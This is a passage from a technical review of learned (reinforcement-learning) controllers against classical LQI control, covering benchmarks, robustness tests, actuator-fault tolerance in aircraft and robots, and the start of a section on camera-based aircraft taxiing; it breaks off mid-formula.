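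where $Q$ sets the price of deviations and $R$ the price of control effort.

DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains two networks. The actor chooses the command, and the critic estimates the total future reward of that command. Training shifts the actor towards commands with higher estimated reward, so the actor can learn to choose poor commands when the critic overestimates their reward.

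TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) is a corrected version of DDPG. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, updates the actor only every second step, and adds a little noise to the commands that the critics learn from.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns a probability distribution over commands. It samples commands from this distribution and raises the probability of those that turn out better than expected. The training formula removes any incentive to change a command's probability by more than 20% in one update.

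TD-MPC2 learns a compressed model of the plant along with its policy. Like model predictive control, it uses its model to plan commands, and it uses a learned estimate of all reward beyond the end of the plan.

Agyei and colleagues trained the learned controllers with the negative of the LQI cost as the reward, using $Q = 10I$ and $R = 1$ on every plant. All five controllers received the full state, including the accumulated error. In theory, no controller can achieve a lower cost than LQI if the plant is linear and the actuator has no limits. A learned controller that settles faster on such a plant therefore makes a different tradeoff between error and effort. The training objective only approximates the LQI cost, because training discounts later rewards and uses discrete time steps.

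Each network trained for 200,000 steps on the reactor described below. On the underwater vehicle, training took about four minutes for PPO and almost an hour for TD-MPC2. During that training, TD-MPC2 lost control in about 4,000 episodes on average and DDPG in about 106. These failures are a good reason to train in a simulator.

### Where the classical controller wins and loses

The first plant is a simulated chemical reactor whose output initially moves the wrong way after a command. The second is a pair of masses joined by a spring, and the controller pushes one mass to position the other. The third is a nonlinear model of the REMUS underwater vehicle, which has to reach a new heading. The fourth is a real 27-gram drone, the Crazyflie, which climbs to 0.5 m, then to 1 m, and then returns to 0.5 m.

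In the table, squared error is $\int e^2\,dt$ and effort is $\int \lvert u \rvert\,dt$. The units differ between plants, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The drone's figures come from real flights.

| Plant and measure | LQI | DDPG | TD3 | PPO | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor: squared error | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Reactor: settling time (s) | 7.7 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
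| Reactor: overshoot (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 12.6 | 34.5 |
| Reactor: effort | 39.9 | 41.7 | 42.3 | 43.4 | 44.4 |
| Two masses: squared error | 6.04 | 7.92 | 8.56 | 7.13 | 7.58 |
| Two masses: settling time (s) | 5.7 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Two masses: overshoot (%) | 11.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Two masses: effort | 15.2 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Vehicle: squared error | 15.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
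| Vehicle: settling time (s) | 6.6 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Vehicle: overshoot (%) | 5.5 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| Vehicle: effort | 11.0 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Drone: squared error | 1.60 | 2.06 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| Drone: settling time (s) | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Drone: overshoot (%) | 30.0 | 28.7 | 21.7 | 24.4 | 22.9 |
| Drone: effort | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

LQI had the smallest squared error on the two masses and the drone, but used the most control effort on both. It was slow on the reactor and the vehicle, and TD3's squared error on the vehicle was almost 90% smaller than LQI's. TD3 performed well on most plants, but had the largest error of the five controllers on the two masses.

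The drone tests also show how much results can differ between simulation and hardware. In simulation, PPO ranked last on squared error, at 2.32, and had an overshoot of 49.9%. On the real drone, it ranked in the middle on error and its overshoot was 24.4%. LQI's overshoot rose from 17% in simulation to 30% on the drone.

Agyei and colleagues conclude in their preprint that the learned controllers are not significantly better than simple state feedback, and they repeat this conclusion for ordinary setpoint tasks in the journal version. They see more promise for learned controllers in plants that are hard to model and in higher-level decisions.

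### Noise, saturation and delay

Agyei and colleagues then added a sudden disturbance and measurement noise to the three simulated plants. On the reactor, TD3 returned to within 2% of the setpoint about 3.5 seconds after the disturbance, compared with 6 seconds for LQI. On the vehicle, the squared errors rose by only about 3 to 12%, but the rudder's total movement, measured as $\int \lvert du/dt \rvert\,dt$, grew from 11.1 to 142.9 under PPO, compared with 10.0 to 12.4 under LQI. PPO held the heading by moving the rudder almost 13 times as much as it had before the disturbance and noise were added, which would wear out a real rudder sooner. A fault requirement that limits only the tracking error would not detect this extra movement.

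The hardest test combined several problems on the vehicle. The rudder was limited to 20° of deflection and 30° per second, and it responded more slowly than the controllers' designs assumed. A disturbance and sensor noise followed. LQI oscillated with growing amplitude. The learned controllers all stayed stable, but DDPG overshot by 58%, TD3 by 46%, PPO by 23% and TD-MPC2 by 20%, and they took 18 to 25 seconds to settle.

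Agyei and colleagues attribute LQI's failure to windup. While the rudder is at its limit, the integral term keeps accumulating error, and the controller later overshoots in the other direction to work off the surplus. This explanation is supported by the fact that the extra sluggishness alone should not have made LQI unstable. For slow movements it acts like a delay of about 0.05 seconds, and LQI's delay margin on the vehicle was 0.69 seconds.

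Control engineers routinely use anti-windup, which stops the integral from growing while the actuator is at its limit, but the LQI in this test did not have it. The learned controllers had an output layer that kept every command within a fixed range, so they were trained with a form of saturation throughout. Agyei and colleagues warn against reading the result as superiority over dedicated robust control. It does show that a learned controller can handle a limit without an explicit rule for it, but losing part of an actuator, or having it jam, is a different problem from reaching its normal limits.

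The study assessed delay only by the delay margin and did not run the plants with delayed readings. LQI had the largest margin on the reactor (1.70 seconds, against 0.70 to 1.61 for the other controllers) and on the vehicle, but the smallest on the two masses (0.17 seconds, against 0.52 for TD3).

The learned controllers do worse on gain margin, which is how much the loop's amplification can increase before the loop becomes unstable. On the two masses it was 21 dB for LQI and 1.4 to 2.9 dB for the others. A margin of 1.4 dB is a factor of 1.18, so an actuator that pushes 20% harder than commanded could make DDPG's loop unstable. These margins are less certain for a network than for LQI because a network is nonlinear and can respond differently at another operating point.

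### The safe-control-gym experiments

Agyei and colleagues did not repeat their tests with different masses or spring stiffnesses. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) covered such changes in an older study, *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, and also separated disturbances by where they enter the control loop. They used safe-control-gym, an open-source set of simulated control tasks. Their main task was the cart-pole, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a hinged pole upright.

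They trained four controllers without disturbances. Two used ordinary methods, PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic, which also rewards variety in the commands). The other two used RARL and RAP, which were designed for robustness. In RARL, a second network learns to push the pole in the most damaging way during training, and RAP uses a population of such opponents.

The tests then injected noise, steps, short pulses and two kinds of repeating wave at three places:

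- **Actions:** an extra force on the cart, in newtons.
- **Observations:** an error in the measured positions, angles and speeds.
- **Dynamics:** taps against the pole, also in newtons.

Each score is an average over 25 episodes of at most 250 steps, and a perfect controller would score 1. All four controllers handled disturbances to their actions better than the other disturbances. PPO kept a nearly perfect score with a constant extra force of up to 5 newtons. A short pulse in the observations had little effect on the scores at any size, but a repeating wave soon brought every score close to zero. Even weak taps on the pole steadily lowered the scores.

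Glossop and colleagues concluded that methods designed for robustness did not consistently do much better than ordinary ones. Adding noise during training did not help much either. Training with noisy observations reduced the score to almost zero, and for taps on the pole, the noise-trained controllers did worse even with twice the training time.

Their supplement qualifies this conclusion. It includes domain randomisation, a simple technique that changes the plant's parameters between training episodes. The table shows PPO's root-mean-square error on the cart-pole, with the pole's length and both masses drawn from increasingly wide ranges during training.

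| Test | No variation | Narrow range | Medium range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cart-pole | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Length and masses × 1.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Length and masses × 8 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Noise in observations and actions | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Taps on the pole | 20.6 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Domain randomisation reduced the error from 17.3 to 0.18 when the cart-pole's parameters were 1.5 times their normal values. The medium and wide ranges include such a cart-pole and the narrow range does not, which probably explains the drop from 11.4 with the narrow range to 0.33 with the medium one. Randomisation also helped somewhat against taps, which were not part of the variation. It had no clear advantage on a harder task, in which a simulated quadrotor follows a circle.

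With a fairly strong opponent, RARL also had a lower error than PPO at 1.5 times the normal parameter values (5.8 against 17.6), but a higher error on the normal cart-pole (3.0 against 0.2). The results for RAP therefore fit the finding that robust methods do no better well, those for RARL fit it only in part, and those for domain randomisation on this task do not fit it.

### Later benchmarks

Later work also found that methods designed to be robust can perform poorly under disturbances, but it has not settled whether they outperform ordinary methods. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 60 simulated tasks with disturbances to observations, actions and the environment. PPO's performance fell quickly as noise increased. OMPO, a method designed for changing conditions, also lost much of its performance when gravity and wind varied. However, Gu and colleagues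 tested the ordinary methods on a running robot with noise and the robust ones on other tasks with changes to the environment, so their main results can't show whether a robust method would have beaten PPO under the same disturbance.

The two studies found different effects of training with noise. In tests by Gu and colleagues, PPO's performance degraded faster when noise was added only after training, and one method that handles safety limits performed better with disturbances than without. The tasks differ too much to tell which result applies more generally.

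Part of the disagreement comes from the word "robust". Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, another test suite, define robust reinforcement learning by the worst case. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of plants that the controller might meet and $J_p(\pi)$ its expected reward on plant $p$, the aim is

$$\max_\pi \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_p(\pi).$$

Domain randomisation instead maximises the average over $\mathcal{P}$, $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{U}(\mathcal{P})}[J_p(\pi)]$. A controller can have an excellent average and still fail on one plant in the set. The average may be the right target for a fleet of delivery robots, but the owner of a single reactor needs a controller that works on that reactor.

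### Seeds, tuning and the choice of disturbances

Agyei and colleagues trained each method from five random starts, or seeds, and say that their main results come from the best of the five networks. These results fairly measure what a method can achieve, but someone who trains once should expect worse results. TD3's overshoot on the vehicle averaged 11.1% across the five seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 8.6% in the main results.

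The overshoot figures for PPO are also inconsistent. The main results give 9.9%, but the five seeds averaged 7.90% with a standard deviation of 0.42, and no five numbers with those statistics can include a value above about 8.8. The main results appeared in the preprint, while the seed statistics were added in the journal version, so the two sets may come from different training runs. The large gaps in the table, such as TD3's lead on the vehicle, probably hold despite this, but differences of a few tenths of a second in settling time are too small to base a purchase on.

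Tuning was also uneven. Agyei and colleagues adapted the learning methods' settings to each task but kept LQI's $Q$ and $R$ the same on every plant, although an engineer would normally adjust them. They say these weights are not necessarily the best for each plant. On the vehicle, LQI never commanded more than about a fifth of TD3's peak rudder angle. A lower $R$ would let it steer harder, so ordinary tuning might remove part of TD3's lead. Agyei and colleagues also expect that DDPG, TD3 and PPO could reach similar performance with enough tuning, in which case a ranking of the three partly reflects how much each was tuned.

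The choice of disturbances can also decide a result. The conclusion that controllers withstand disturbed actions better than disturbed observations compares newtons with metres and radians, which have no common scale. It would be stronger if the disturbance sizes came from real motors and sensors. The largest disturbance is also not always the hardest. In the cart-pole table, PPO without variation did far worse at 1.5 times the normal parameters than at 8 times, perhaps because a very long pole falls slowly. Testing only the two ends of the range would have missed the worst result, so a fault requirement that covers a range of sizes needs tests inside the range too.

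### Rare bad runs behind a good average

If a controller drops the pole in one run out of 200, the chance that 25 test episodes contain no such run is $0.995^{25}$, or about 88%. If one does occur, it lowers the average by at most 4%, so the controller looks slightly weaker rather than prone to occasional failure. Glossop and colleagues also started every test from the same state, so their tests could not reveal whether other starting positions were dangerous. Their result for PPO under noise may be an example of rare failures hidden in an average. The mean error is 2.5 with a standard deviation of 6.0, and since an error can't be negative, a few very bad results must have produced most of that mean.

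Running more random tests helps only slowly. An alternative is to search for bad runs directly. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, did this with an evolutionary algorithm that varied the starting state and kept the states that led to the worst scores. One of their tasks was to swing up a pendulum and hold it upright. They tested deep networks, very small networks and short formulas fitted to a deep network's behaviour.

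Two of the formulas averaged −165 and −207 over 100 random starts of 200 steps each, not far from the deep network's −149. The search then found a 1,000-step run in which a formula of this kind scored −9,869.6. This equals $-1000\,\pi^2$, the score of a pendulum that hangs straight down throughout. Over 200 steps, such a pendulum would score about −1,970, roughly ten times worse than the two formulas' averages.

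The deep network was more reliable, and its worst pendulum run was much milder. When Cyranka and colleagues halved the simulator's time step, it averaged about 761 out of 1,000 on the cart-pole, with a standard deviation of only 18. The search still found a starting state from which the network lost control and the speeds kept growing. The researchers could prove that such runs are real, and not rounding errors in the simulator, for many of the simpler controllers, but they could not prove the deep network's scores because the error bounds grew too fast over a long run of a large network.

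## Actuator failures in aircraft and underwater vehicles

A search for dangerous starting states, like the one by Cyranka and colleagues, assumes that the controller's commands have their normal effect on the plant. An actuator failure, such as a jammed tail surface or a dead thruster, changes that effect, so a rule that worked before the failure can be wrong afterwards. Designers have two main ways to deal with this.

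The older approach is fault detection and isolation. A program predicts how the plant should respond to each command and compares the prediction with the measurements. A difference that stays above a threshold indicates a fault (detection), and the pattern of differences indicates which component has failed (isolation). The system then switches to a control rule prepared for that fault, or it estimates the fault's size and compensates. If an aircraft rolls at 3° per second instead of the expected 10°, and its pitch and yaw are normal, its ailerons have probably lost 70% of their effect. The controller can compensate by commanding 3.3 times the usual deflection, as long as the ailerons can move that far.

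Preparing a rule for every fault works when the list is short. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* calls the approach brittle because there are soon too many combinations of faults to cover. The robot in that study has eight thrusters, and up to four can be weak, dead or stuck open. That makes 7,459 combinations, without counting how weak or how far open each thruster is.

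The other way is to train one policy on many simulated faults and use it for all of them without a diagnosis. False alarms can't affect such a policy. But it may control the plant less accurately under a given fault than a rule made for that fault, and its response to a fault it wasn't trained on is hard to predict.

### NASA's F-15 and its learning networks

In early 2006 NASA flew a heavily modified F-15 fighter with neural networks that kept learning in flight, only from the difference between the response the pilot should have got and the aircraft's actual response. The networks used no fault diagnosis and had no earlier training on faults. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes the design and the first results.

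The main controller did not learn. It calculated how a well-behaved aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick, used a simplified model of the F-15 to choose surface positions that should produce this response, and corrected the remaining error. Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, each added a correction $U_{ad}$ to its commands:

$$U_{ad} = \sum_i w_i b_i, \qquad \dot w_i = -G\,Z\,b_i - \text{damping}.$$

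The inputs $b_i$ include the controller's own commands and the angle of attack, $Z$ measures the current error, and $G$ sets the speed of learning. A weight $w_i$ keeps changing while its input and the error are both present, and the damping term limits its growth. Engineers also added a dead zone so that the networks did not learn from small errors. They set its width at 120% of the errors seen in simulated manoeuvres of a healthy aircraft.

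To simulate the failure, software froze the left stabilator at its trim position (the position for steady flight) or 2° or 4° away from it. The stabilators are the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. With the left one frozen, pulling the stick produced half the normal pitching moment. It also rolled the aircraft, because only the right surface moved, and this unwanted roll was faster than the pitch.

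Two test pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). With no failure, both gave a 2 for fine tracking, which meant holding a precise position. The table shows their fine-tracking ratings with the failure.

| Frozen position | Pilot A, networks off | Pilot A, networks on | Pilot B, networks off | Pilot B, networks on |
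|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | 5, on a later date 3 | 3 | 4 | Pitch 4, roll 7 |
| −2° | 3 | 2 | 3 | Pitch 4, roll 7 |
| −4° | 3 | 3 | 3 | Pitch 4, roll 4 |

If pilot A's later rating is the baseline, the networks improved one of the six results, left two unchanged and made three worse. Practice also makes the networks' effect hard to measure. Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 with practice alone, a larger gain than the networks achieved in any test. The pilots had unconsciously learned to move the stick diagonally, which cancelled some of the unwanted roll.

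The measurements also showed the improvement at −2°. With the networks, the aircraft responded faster in pitch, and a pull on the stick caused about 30% less roll. The pilot noticed both changes.

Pilot B's ratings of 7 came from pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced it to a weight in the pitch network that had grown to 0.33 and fed roll commands into the pitch axis. The weight reduced the coupling between the axes but distorted the aircraft's roll response. In their model of the aircraft, a larger weight in the roll network corrected the distortion. In flight that weight hardly changed, because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, where the network does not learn, even while the aircraft was oscillating. The dead zone's threshold had been based on a healthy aircraft.

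A later redesign performed better. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, found a second cause of the oscillations. One group of network inputs included the output of the controller's error-correcting part, which rises and falls with the error that drives the learning. The weights for that group therefore grew quickly in one direction, and a delay of 50 to 60 milliseconds between the networks and the flight computer worsened the resulting oscillations. The redesign dropped this input, used one smaller dead zone per axis, slowed learning during abrupt manoeuvres, and let unused weights shrink.

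With the stabilator frozen at trim, the average fine-tracking rating was 4 without networks, 5 with the first version and 3 with the new one. The 5 is consistent with averaging pilot A's 3 and pilot B's 7 for roll. Using pilot B's pitch rating instead would give 3.5, and the first version would look like a small improvement over flying without networks. Burken and colleagues say a definitive rating would need more data. Their measurement of roll-rate error is more convincing. When the pilots banked from side to side, the largest error was about 14° per second without networks, about the same or worse with the first version, and 7° per second with the new one.

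Even the first version helped with another kind of failure, in which software made the test aircraft's canards (small wings in front of the main wing) respond wrongly, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* covers these flights, and Burken and colleagues report that the networks generally improved pitch performance significantly. This is probably because the loss of stability appeared mainly in pitch, where formation flying produces errors large enough to learn from.

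The design also came with a proof that the tracking error and the weights stay within bounds. The F-15 flights show that such a proof can be of little use to a pilot, because an oscillation can stay within bounds and still make formation flying difficult.

### A simulated Cessna Citation

Researchers at Delft University of Technology took the opposite approach of training networks thoroughly in advance and leaving them unchanged in flight. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Dally (2021) used soft actor-critic, which rewards varied commands during training, on a detailed simulation of a Cessna Citation business jet. One network converted the altitude error into a target pitch angle. Another moved the elevator, ailerons and rudder to reach the target pitch and roll and to keep sideslip, the angle at which the aircraft drifts sideways through the air, at zero.

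Dally measured accuracy with a normalised error, which averages the mean absolute errors of altitude, roll and sideslip after dividing each by a reference range. On a healthy aircraft in climbing turns of up to 40° of bank, the error was 2.64%. Training included no failures. Dally then introduced six failures, three in the actuators and three elsewhere in the aircraft, and also retrained the inner network on each one for comparison.

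| Failure | Original controller | Controller retrained on the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rudder stuck at −15° | Completes the climb, but roll is off by 15° and pitch by 5° | Roll and pitch almost normal, large sideslip |
| Ailerons 70% less effective | Almost no change | Slower in roll, some oscillation in pitch |
| Elevator limited to ±2.5° | Follows the path, at half the usual maximum pitch rate | Altitude error twice that of the healthy aircraft |
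| Tail damage: 70% less elevator effect and pitch damping | Stable, with large pitch and altitude errors | Similar elevator commands, most quantities close to target |
| Ice on the wings | Altitude off by 20 m, 13% slower | Larger altitude error |
| Centre of gravity 25 cm further back | Large altitude error in the descent | Smaller pitch error, sudden nose-up movements |

Dally concludes that retraining did not help in five of the six cases and attributes this to the difficulty of learning on a damaged aircraft. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the original controller flew the first part of each flight and the retrained one flew the rest. With the limited elevator, for instance, the retrained controller had to begin a climb with the failure already present.

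Dally attributes the original controller's success with failures it had not encountered before to the variety of commands in training and the ability of deep networks to generalise. A simpler explanation may partly account for it. The inner network commands changes in each surface's position rather than the position itself, so it can keep adding deflection while an error remains, much as integral action does. When the ailerons were weakened, it more than doubled their deflection.

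Only 7 of 27 training runs (26%) produced a controller with an error below 5% on the healthy aircraft. A designer can discard the others before delivery, so unreliable training adds more to the work of development than to the risk in flight.

Teirlinck (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, combined a similar pretrained network with learning in flight. The hybrid keeps the trained layers frozen and inserts new layers between them. At the start these pass every signal through unchanged, so the aircraft begins with the pretrained behaviour. A learning rule then adjusts the new layers with the help of a small linear model of the aircraft,

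$$\Delta x_{t+1} \approx F_t\,\Delta x_t + G_t\,\Delta u_t,$$

where $\Delta x$ is the latest change in the aircraft's motion and $\Delta u$ the latest change in the surfaces. The program updates $F_t$ and $G_t$ at every step, 100 times a second. $G_t$ contains the present effect of each surface, so a loss of elevator effectiveness should appear there as smaller numbers. This is identification of a kind, although the program never declares a fault or gives it a name.

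The table compares the two controllers on flights with at most 20° of bank. The failures began after 30 seconds and were new to both controllers.

| Condition | Pretrained network only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 2.76% | 2.02% |
| Elevator 70% less effective | 7.99% | 2.53% |
| Ailerons 90% less effective | 3.28% | 2.46% |

With the weakened elevator, the pretrained network's error almost tripled, while the hybrid's rose by a quarter. The other differences are too small to conclude much from, because Teirlinck did not repeat these flights with several independently trained networks.

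The hybrid was more accurate but oscillated more in pitch, especially with noisy sensors. It must also first learn for about a minute on a healthy aircraft, and this succeeded in only 72% of 50 attempts with the standard settings. Smaller random starting weights in the critic raised the success rate to 100%, and larger ones lowered it to 48%. If learning goes badly in flight, Teirlinck proposes that the system could reset the new layers and return to the pretrained behaviour. This requires an onboard way to detect the failure in time.

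### A critic that sees the fault

The thruster study trains one policy across many faults but adds a way to use the simulator's knowledge of them. Its robot is a simulated platform that floats on a plane, with eight thrusters and a reaction wheel, and it stands in for small robots in microgravity laboratories and shallow water. The robot starts up to 3 m from a goal and succeeds if it stays within 5 cm of it for 50 consecutive steps. Training uses PPO and proceeds as follows:

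1. At the start of an episode, the simulator picks up to four thrusters and makes each one weak, dead or stuck open. It records the result in a list $D$ of 16 numbers, a strength and an offset for each thruster.
2. The actor receives only the robot's position relative to the goal, its orientation and its speeds. It never receives $D$.
3. The critic receives both the actor's inputs $o$ and the list $D$.
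4. The training program compares the total reward that followed a command with the critic's estimate of it, $A = \hat{R} - V(o, D)$. It makes commands with a positive $A$ more likely and those with a negative $A$ less likely.
5. After training, the designer discards the critic and installs the actor alone.

An invented example shows why step 3 matters. Suppose that healthy episodes average a reward of 100, episodes with four dead thrusters average 40, and both are equally common. A critic without fault information predicts 70 for each. If the actor does well with four dead thrusters and earns 45, its score is 45 − 70 = −25, so training discourages good commands. A critic with fault information predicts 40, and the same commands score +5. The first critic's errors would largely cancel out over very many episodes, but until then they add noise that obscures the useful signal.

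The next table shows how often each policy succeeded with four simultaneous faults of mixed types.

| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Actor told the true fault | 82.4% |
| Actor with memory, critic sees the fault | 70.2% |
| Actor without memory, critic sees the fault | 66.4% |
| Actor with memory, critic doesn't see the fault | 1.9 to 4.0% |
| Baseline trained without faults | 4.8% |

*Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* describes its baseline as trained without faults in one place and with faults in another. This doesn't affect the conclusion about the critic, because the actors with memory and a blind critic were trained on the same faults as the best policy. The one of the same size as the best policy reached 4.0%, compared with 70.2% for the best policy. Such a large gain from a better training signal is surprising, though, and the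 evidence for it comes from three random seeds and one simulated task.

The actor behind the 66.4% figure has no memory and receives only the present position and motion, so it can't identify which thruster has failed. It must have learned a way of steering that tolerates most faults. Information about the fault would still help, more for some types of fault than for others. With four weak thrusters, the policy given the fault succeeded in 98.8% of episodes, compared with 96.2% for the best policy without that information. With four thrusters stuck open, the figures were 84.8% and 72.7%, and with four dead, 80.1% and 52.2%.

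### Whether the controller has to know the fault

The thruster study also tested a version that estimates the fault from the last 32 observations and passes the estimate to the actor. An operator can read the estimate, but adding it lowered the success rate with four faults by 11 percentage points. A thruster that is stuck open pushes constantly regardless of the command, and the robot's past motion may not be enough to identify the fault.

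In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) reached the opposite result with simulated walking robots and a robot arm. Their estimator uses the last ten steps of commands and movements to score each joint from 0 (failed) to 1 (healthy). The policy receives these scores and can shift work to stronger joints. Training corrects the estimator using each joint's true strength, which is available in the simulator.

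Training with weakened joints helped little unless the policy also received estimates of each joint's health. On flat ground, the two-legged robot Cassie earned an average reward of 14.9 with ordinary training, 16.9 with weakened joints in training, and 52.1 with the estimates as well. In a cube-stacking task, a robot arm succeeded in 12.2%, 11.1% and 27.4% of attempts, respectively. Policies given a single number for the whole robot's health also did worse than those given one number per joint.

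The two studies may disagree because the thruster study added its estimate to a policy whose critic already saw the true fault, which left less to improve. Zhang and colleagues did not test a policy whose critic alone sees the true joint strengths, which might have recovered part of the gain. Their faults are also easier to estimate, since each weakens a joint in proportion to its command and none adds an unwanted push. An estimate probably helps when the robot's movements clearly reveal the fault, and otherwise hurts.

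### Faults outside the training range

A fault counts as seen if training included faults of the same type, size and number, with a similar onset. It can be unseen in any of these respects, and good results on faults unseen in one respect are weak evidence of how a controller will handle faults unseen in another.

Most of the thruster results concern seen faults, because the tests drew them from the same ranges as the training. The exception is one test in which the faults appeared at step 100 of 400, whereas in training they were present from the start of every episode. With this later onset, success with four faults fell from 70.2% to 64.7%. The success rate of the policy that was given the fault also fell, from 82.4% to 75.5%, so the drop probably comes from the harder task and not from a failure to handle the new timing.

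The study of weakened joints covered 14,716 combinations of joints, strengths and tasks, with up to eight of twelve joints weakened at once. This coverage is thorough, but it can't settle how the method handles unseen faults, because Zhang and colleagues do not state which strengths and numbers of weakened joints occurred in training. They leave locked joints, slow responses and strengths that change over time for future work. The method also did not always beat the ordinary controller; with the arm, it did so in 81.8% of conditions.

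Of these designs, the Citation controllers had the clearest test on unseen faults because they were trained without any faults. The evidence covers many types of failure, but for each type it comes from only one trained controller and one flight.

A tester can create unseen faults by leaving some out of training. For the floating robot, training could include at most three failed thrusters and the test four, or training could leave out thrusters that are stuck open and the test could include them. A drop in success would show how much the result depends on having guessed the right faults. A buyer cannot learn this if the supplier reports only a success rate "under actuator faults".

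### What the remaining actuators can do

Some faults are beyond any controller. For a robot with thrusters, the total force and torque is

$$w = \sum_i (s_i u_i + \delta_i)\,b_i, \qquad 0 \le u_i \le 1,$$

where $b_i$ is the push and twist of thruster $i$ at full power, $s_i$ its remaining strength, and $\delta_i$ its unwanted constant push. As the commands $u_i$ vary over their range, $w$ covers a limited set of values. If a task needs a force outside this set, neither better training nor a perfect diagnosis can supply it.

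Suppose the robot's eight thrusters push in four directions, two in each. Then 54 of the 70 ways to lose four thrusters leave at least one direction with no thrust. The robot may still be able to move in that direction by turning with its reaction wheel and using another thruster, but this takes time and means it can't hold a fixed heading. The thruster study's success criterion allows this because it limits position but not heading. Even so, the policy that was given the fault information failed in a fifth of the episodes with four dead thrusters. Some of those episodes may have been physically impossible, while others may only have been too hard for that learned policy.

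One way to tell whether an error comes from the controller or the aircraft is to look for any controller that can do the task with the same fault. With the Citation's elevator weakened, the pretrained network had an error of 7.99% and the hybrid 2.53%, so most of the larger error came from the controller. An elevator that can move 20° and has lost 70% of its effect is still as powerful as a healthy one limited to 6°, and Dally's controller flew a similar path with its elevator limited to 2.5°. By contrast, with the rudder stuck at 15°, sideslip stayed large even after retraining, and every controller would probably fail a requirement to keep it at zero.

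A requirement therefore has to say which reduced task counts as success after each fault. The limits below are invented.

| Fault | Task that counts as success |
|---|---|
| Robot: one failed thruster | Reach the goal and stay within 5 cm |
| Robot: two to four failed thrusters | Reach the goal within 20 cm, at any heading, in twice the time |
| Robot: goal out of reach | Shut off the working thrusters and report its position |
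| Aircraft: jammed rudder | Hold altitude within 50 m in turns of up to 20° of bank, with no limit on sideslip |

Researchers already choose reduced tasks, though they don't always present them as such. Teirlinck lowered the steepest bank from 40° to 20° for the failure tests. Dally counted the flight with the jammed rudder as a success because the aircraft stayed stable and completed its climb, although its roll was off by 15°. That error may be acceptable for climbing away from the ground, but hardly for landing. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* cites a learned controller by Hamamatsu and colleagues that only has to bring a damaged underwater robot to the surface. It works on three different designs without identifying the fault, and it succeeded in 85.7% of real-world tests.

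## A camera-guided taxiing aircraft: searching for failures

The controllers tested on damaged aircraft and robots received positions, angles and speeds as numbers. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway, instead uses pictures from a forward-facing camera on the right wing. A neural network, the only learned part of the system, uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, $\hat p$, and the angle between the aircraft and the line, $\hat\theta$. A handwritten rule converts the two estimates into a steering angle. *SAVER* (2024) gives one version of the rule, $\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$.

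### Average image error and the path of the aircraft

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues measured TaxiNet's mean error on 11,108 images from Boeing as 1.185 m in position and 7.86° in angle. These errors are averaged over separate images, but a moving aircraft takes images in sequence, and each steering command changes the next image.

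If the position estimates alternate between 1.2 m too far left and 1.2 m too far right from one image to the next, the steering corrections nearly cancel out and the aircraft stays close to the line. If every estimate is 1.2 m too far left, the average size of the error is the same, but the aircraft settles 1.2 m to the right of the line, much as the tank with the biased thermometer settled at the wrong temperature.

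A low average error can also hide large errors on a short stretch of runway. A network that is exact along 1,960 m of a 2,000 m runway and wrong by 10 m on the remaining 40 m has a mean error of only 0.2 m. At 5 m/s, the aircraft spends eight seconds on those 40 m, steering by estimates that are 10 m off.

A network can also make errors that don't take the aircraft off course. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) compares two networks for the same task. One had a small bias on one side of the line, and the other had large errors far from the line on the opposite side. Both kept the simulated aircraft on course well enough because the steering rule tolerated their errors.

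### Requirements with a score

A closed-loop test needs a requirement about the whole path. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. It combines limits on measured quantities with time intervals, and its main operators are $\square$ ("at every moment in the interval") and $\lozenge$ ("at some moment in the interval"). If $e(t)$ is the aircraft's true distance from the centreline in metres, a requirement for a 30-second test is

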